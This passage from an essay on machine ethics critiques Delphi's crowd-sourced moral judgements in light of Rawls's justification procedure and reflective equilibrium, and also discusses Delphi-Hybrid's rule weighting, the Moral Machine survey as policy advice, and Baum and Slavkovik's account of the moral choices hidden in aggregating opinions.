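3. They help to settle existing disputes and difficult new cases in a way that nearly all competent judges accept.
4. When a principle conflicts with some of the considered judgements, people decide on reflection that the judgements were mistaken.

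The second test requires the kind of debate that Talat and colleagues find missing from Delphi. The fourth can detect shared errors. Rawls's example is that people often blame others for traits those others could not have changed. When someone points out that the blame conflicts with a principle they accept, they frequently withdraw it.

O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, defends Rawls against the charge of subjectivism and argues that ethics has to appeal to a moral consensus at some point. This seems right, since every argument has to start somewhere, and crowd-sourcing might help find out where people agree. But O'Neil means a consensus among competent judges, and selecting judges carefully does not guarantee an impartial result. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, complains that the outcome of Rawls's project was more doctrinaire from the start than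 the method should have allowed.

### One half of reflective equilibrium

According to Jiang and colleagues, Rawls foresaw that a purely bottom-up method would absorb common prejudices, and later amended it so that ethics works "from both ends". The amended method is reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as adjusting principles and judgements to each other in light of argument and theory.

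Suppose a wedding guest thinks it wrong for two men to kiss on the dance floor, but not for a man and a woman. The guest also accepts the principle that an act can't be wrong for one couple and fine for another unless there is a relevant difference between them. The guest can look for such a difference, revise the principle or give up the judgement. The guest reaches equilibrium when principles and judgements agree and the guest no longer sees a reason to change either.

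The guest may recognise the objection as mere discomfort at something unfamiliar. Reflection can thus show people that what they took for a moral judgement was a matter of custom or taste. A dataset of first reactions would still record the kiss as negative.

Reflective equilibrium can be narrow or wide. In the narrow kind, a person looks for principles that fit their existing judgements and makes only small corrections to those judgements. In the wide kind, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from elsewhere, and may change their views completely. Rawls thought moral philosophy should aim for the wide kind, though he doubted that anyone could fully reach it.

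The designers say Delphi does not complete both ends of this process but gives future work a firm bottom-up foundation. Delphi supplies judgements but no principles to test them against, and it gives the people who made those judgements no way to reconsider them.

Their history of Rawls's thought is also too simple. The fourth test in his 1951 paper already allowed principles to overturn judgements, and when Rawls (1999) explains reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice*, he notes that he is following the general point of view of that paper. He does not conduct a poll in the book either. He writes that for its purposes "the views of the reader and the author are the only ones that count", and that other people's opinions serve only to clear our own heads.

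The designers could find better support in a disagreement about where reflection should start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a permissive view on which any opinions may enter the process, because reflection will correct them. It also gives a reason against Rawls's requirement that the initial judgements be confident. A person on the far right might have only a weak and hazy sense that equality matters, and excluding it would remove something that could change their mind. The permissive view would accept Norm Bank's quick verdicts as a starting point, but it relies entirely on later reflection, which Delphi doesn't do.

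### Adding Gert's rules

Delphi-Hybrid is the designers' most ambitious attempt to supplement Delphi's verdicts, which it combines with verdicts from rules based on Gert's ten principles. To apply the rules to an act such as "shooting a bear to save your child", the program uses a second language model, COMET, to guess what the act involves, such as a wish to protect someone. It then searches these guesses for words connected with Gert's principles. For example, if the guesses point more strongly to protecting life than to killing, a rule may classify the act as neutral.

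All the verdicts go into a graph, in which a line joins any two that logically conflict. The program then chooses which verdicts to keep. Let $x_i$ be 1 if it keeps verdict $i$ and 0 if it drops it, and let $w_i$ be the verdict's weight. For each conflicting pair, $x_{ij}$ can be 1 only if the program drops at least one of the two. The program looks for the choice that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j)} x_{ij}, \qquad \text{where } x_{ij} \le 2 - x_i - x_j$$

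It therefore gains by keeping heavily weighted verdicts and by resolving conflicts. Delphi's verdicts on the query and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and all the others have a weight of 1.

Suppose Delphi accepts "performing genocide if it creates jobs", and $n$ other verdicts contradict it. Delphi's verdict has weight 3 and the others have weight 1 each. Keeping only Delphi's verdict scores $3+n$, and keeping only the others scores $n+n$, so it takes at least four to overrule Delphi. If Delphi makes the same mistake about one paraphrase, the scores are $6+2n$ and $n+2n$, and it takes at least seven. Jiang and colleagues call the rules top-down constraints, but a rule against killing counts here only as one more vote, with a third of the weight of Delphi's.

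Delphi-Hybrid's 3.7-point gain on morally charged queries and 2.0-point loss on Norm Bank examples are both changes in agreement with crowdworkers. Overturning a prejudice that most annotators shared would have lowered its score. The gain shows that the rules helped Delphi avoid errors that people rarely make, such as approving of genocide, but it is not evidence that principles can correct the crowd's judgement. Delphi+ has the same limitation, because the researchers chose its extra queries about social justice but left the answers to crowdworkers.

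Rules like Gert's could partly restore the moral/conventional distinction that Delphi's labels lack. The graph records which rules applied, so the program could report that its verdict on hitting a stranger is based on a moral principle, while its verdict on wearing pyjamas to a funeral is based only on Delphi's prediction.

Using rules to draw the moral/conventional distinction would misclassify some acts. Drinking soy milk when allergic to it can cause pain, so the program would have to check who gets hurt. One of the principles concerns obeying the law, and laws can enforce conventions such as dress codes. Cleaning a toilet with the national flag might trigger no rule, though a patriot may regard it as a serious moral wrong. Rules can therefore add a distinction chosen by the designers, but they can't recover the one the annotators would have drawn.

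Designers could make better use of the graph by adding versions of each act in which someone gives permission. The program could then mark the verdicts that don't change as independent of authority. This wouldn't require a list of moral principles, but it would only work if Delphi had learned how permission affects people's verdicts.

### Crowd-sourcing as advice

*Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, a Behavioral Scientist article by the researchers behind the Moral Machine, defends a more modest use of public opinion. It argues that policymakers should consult results like the survey's alongside expert advice, because even well-meaning experts have to find out what the public cares about. It says engineers should not program cars with those results.

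Telephone polls are expensive and miss people who don't answer, and public consultations on new regulations mainly attract people who already follow the subject. An online platform can reach far more people and vary the details of each dilemma at random, which shows which details influence people's choices. The Moral Machine varied nine features, such as the number of people at risk, their ages and whether they were crossing legally.

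The team compared the results with the guidelines of a German expert commission on self-driving cars. Both the public and the experts would sacrifice animals to save people, but the public largely favoured sparing children over the elderly, while the experts rejected any discrimination by age. The team doesn't conclude that the experts should give way, but says that policymakers who reject a popular view need to anticipate the public's reaction and explain their decision. The team also suggests using public preferences as a tiebreaker when experts disagree. The commission, for instance, recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries, but prohibited offsetting victims against one another.

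This proposal avoids most of Talat and colleagues' objections. The survey is openly a report of opinion, officials can reject it, and citizens can hold officials responsible for their decisions. The tiebreaker is the riskiest part, because it lets the majority settle the questions on which careful people disagree. The team also acknowledges that respondents chose to visit the website, so the results may not represent the public.

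Even as advice, the figures would be more useful if they included visitors' reasons. Visitors in countries with a strong rule of law were more willing than visitors elsewhere to spare people who crossed legally at the expense of jaywalkers. Some may have thought that jaywalkers wrongly endanger others, and some may simply have wanted to punish rule-breaking. A regulator would have good reason to treat these two attitudes differently, but can't tell which one a visitor had from a choice between two groups of pedestrians.

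### The moral choices inside a vote

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining opinions still requires taking sides in ethics, but moves the moral choices into how the opinions are combined, where they are harder to see. Someone has to decide whose opinions count, how to record and weigh them, and which procedure turns them into a decision.

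The choice of procedure alone can change the answer. Suppose that four annotators label an act negative, three discretionary and three positive:

| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the most common label | negative |
| Merge "discretionary" with "positive", then take the majority | not negative |
| Rank the labels from negative to positive and take the middle one | discretionary |

All three procedures are reasonable, and Delphi's designers used the second when they merged the two labels for testing. The annotators' opinions are the same under each one, so the designer's choice of procedure determines whether the machine condemns the act.

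Baum and Slavkovik cite a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about procedures that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow showed that no such procedure can always meet three conditions that each sound reasonable: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too; the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person dictates the result. The theorem doesn't determine which condition to relax, so the designer has to decide.

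Voting also doesn't remove the need to weigh moral considerations. Baum and Slavkovik discuss a program that must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The picture shows a naked child who is still alive as an adult, but it is also an important record of the horrors of war. If the program's designers ask the public instead of weighing dignity against historical truth themselves, each respondent has to do the weighing. The result doesn't show how they did it, and two people who vote the same way may have weighed the considerations differently.

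Chatbot developers face the same questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model on people's ratings of its answers, so they have to choose the raters and decide how to combine their preferences. Baum and Slavkovik would let developers keep using such methods, but ask them to state the moral assumptions behind each choice and to leave the results open to challenge and revision.

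Some matters arguably shouldn't go to a vote. Baum and Slavkovik draw on the economist Amartya Sen's condition of liberalism, which gives individuals the final say over certain decisions. For example, someone who objects to nudity may want their own phone to block nude images, and what most other users find acceptable is irrelevant to that choice.

Delphi's discretionary label marks acts that are up to the individual, which seems to respect this condition, but the annotators decide which acts get the label. If most of them thought the colour of a house was the neighbours' business, Delphi would learn to call a purple house bad. The owner's freedom to choose would then depend on majority opinion, when it is supposed to be independent of it.
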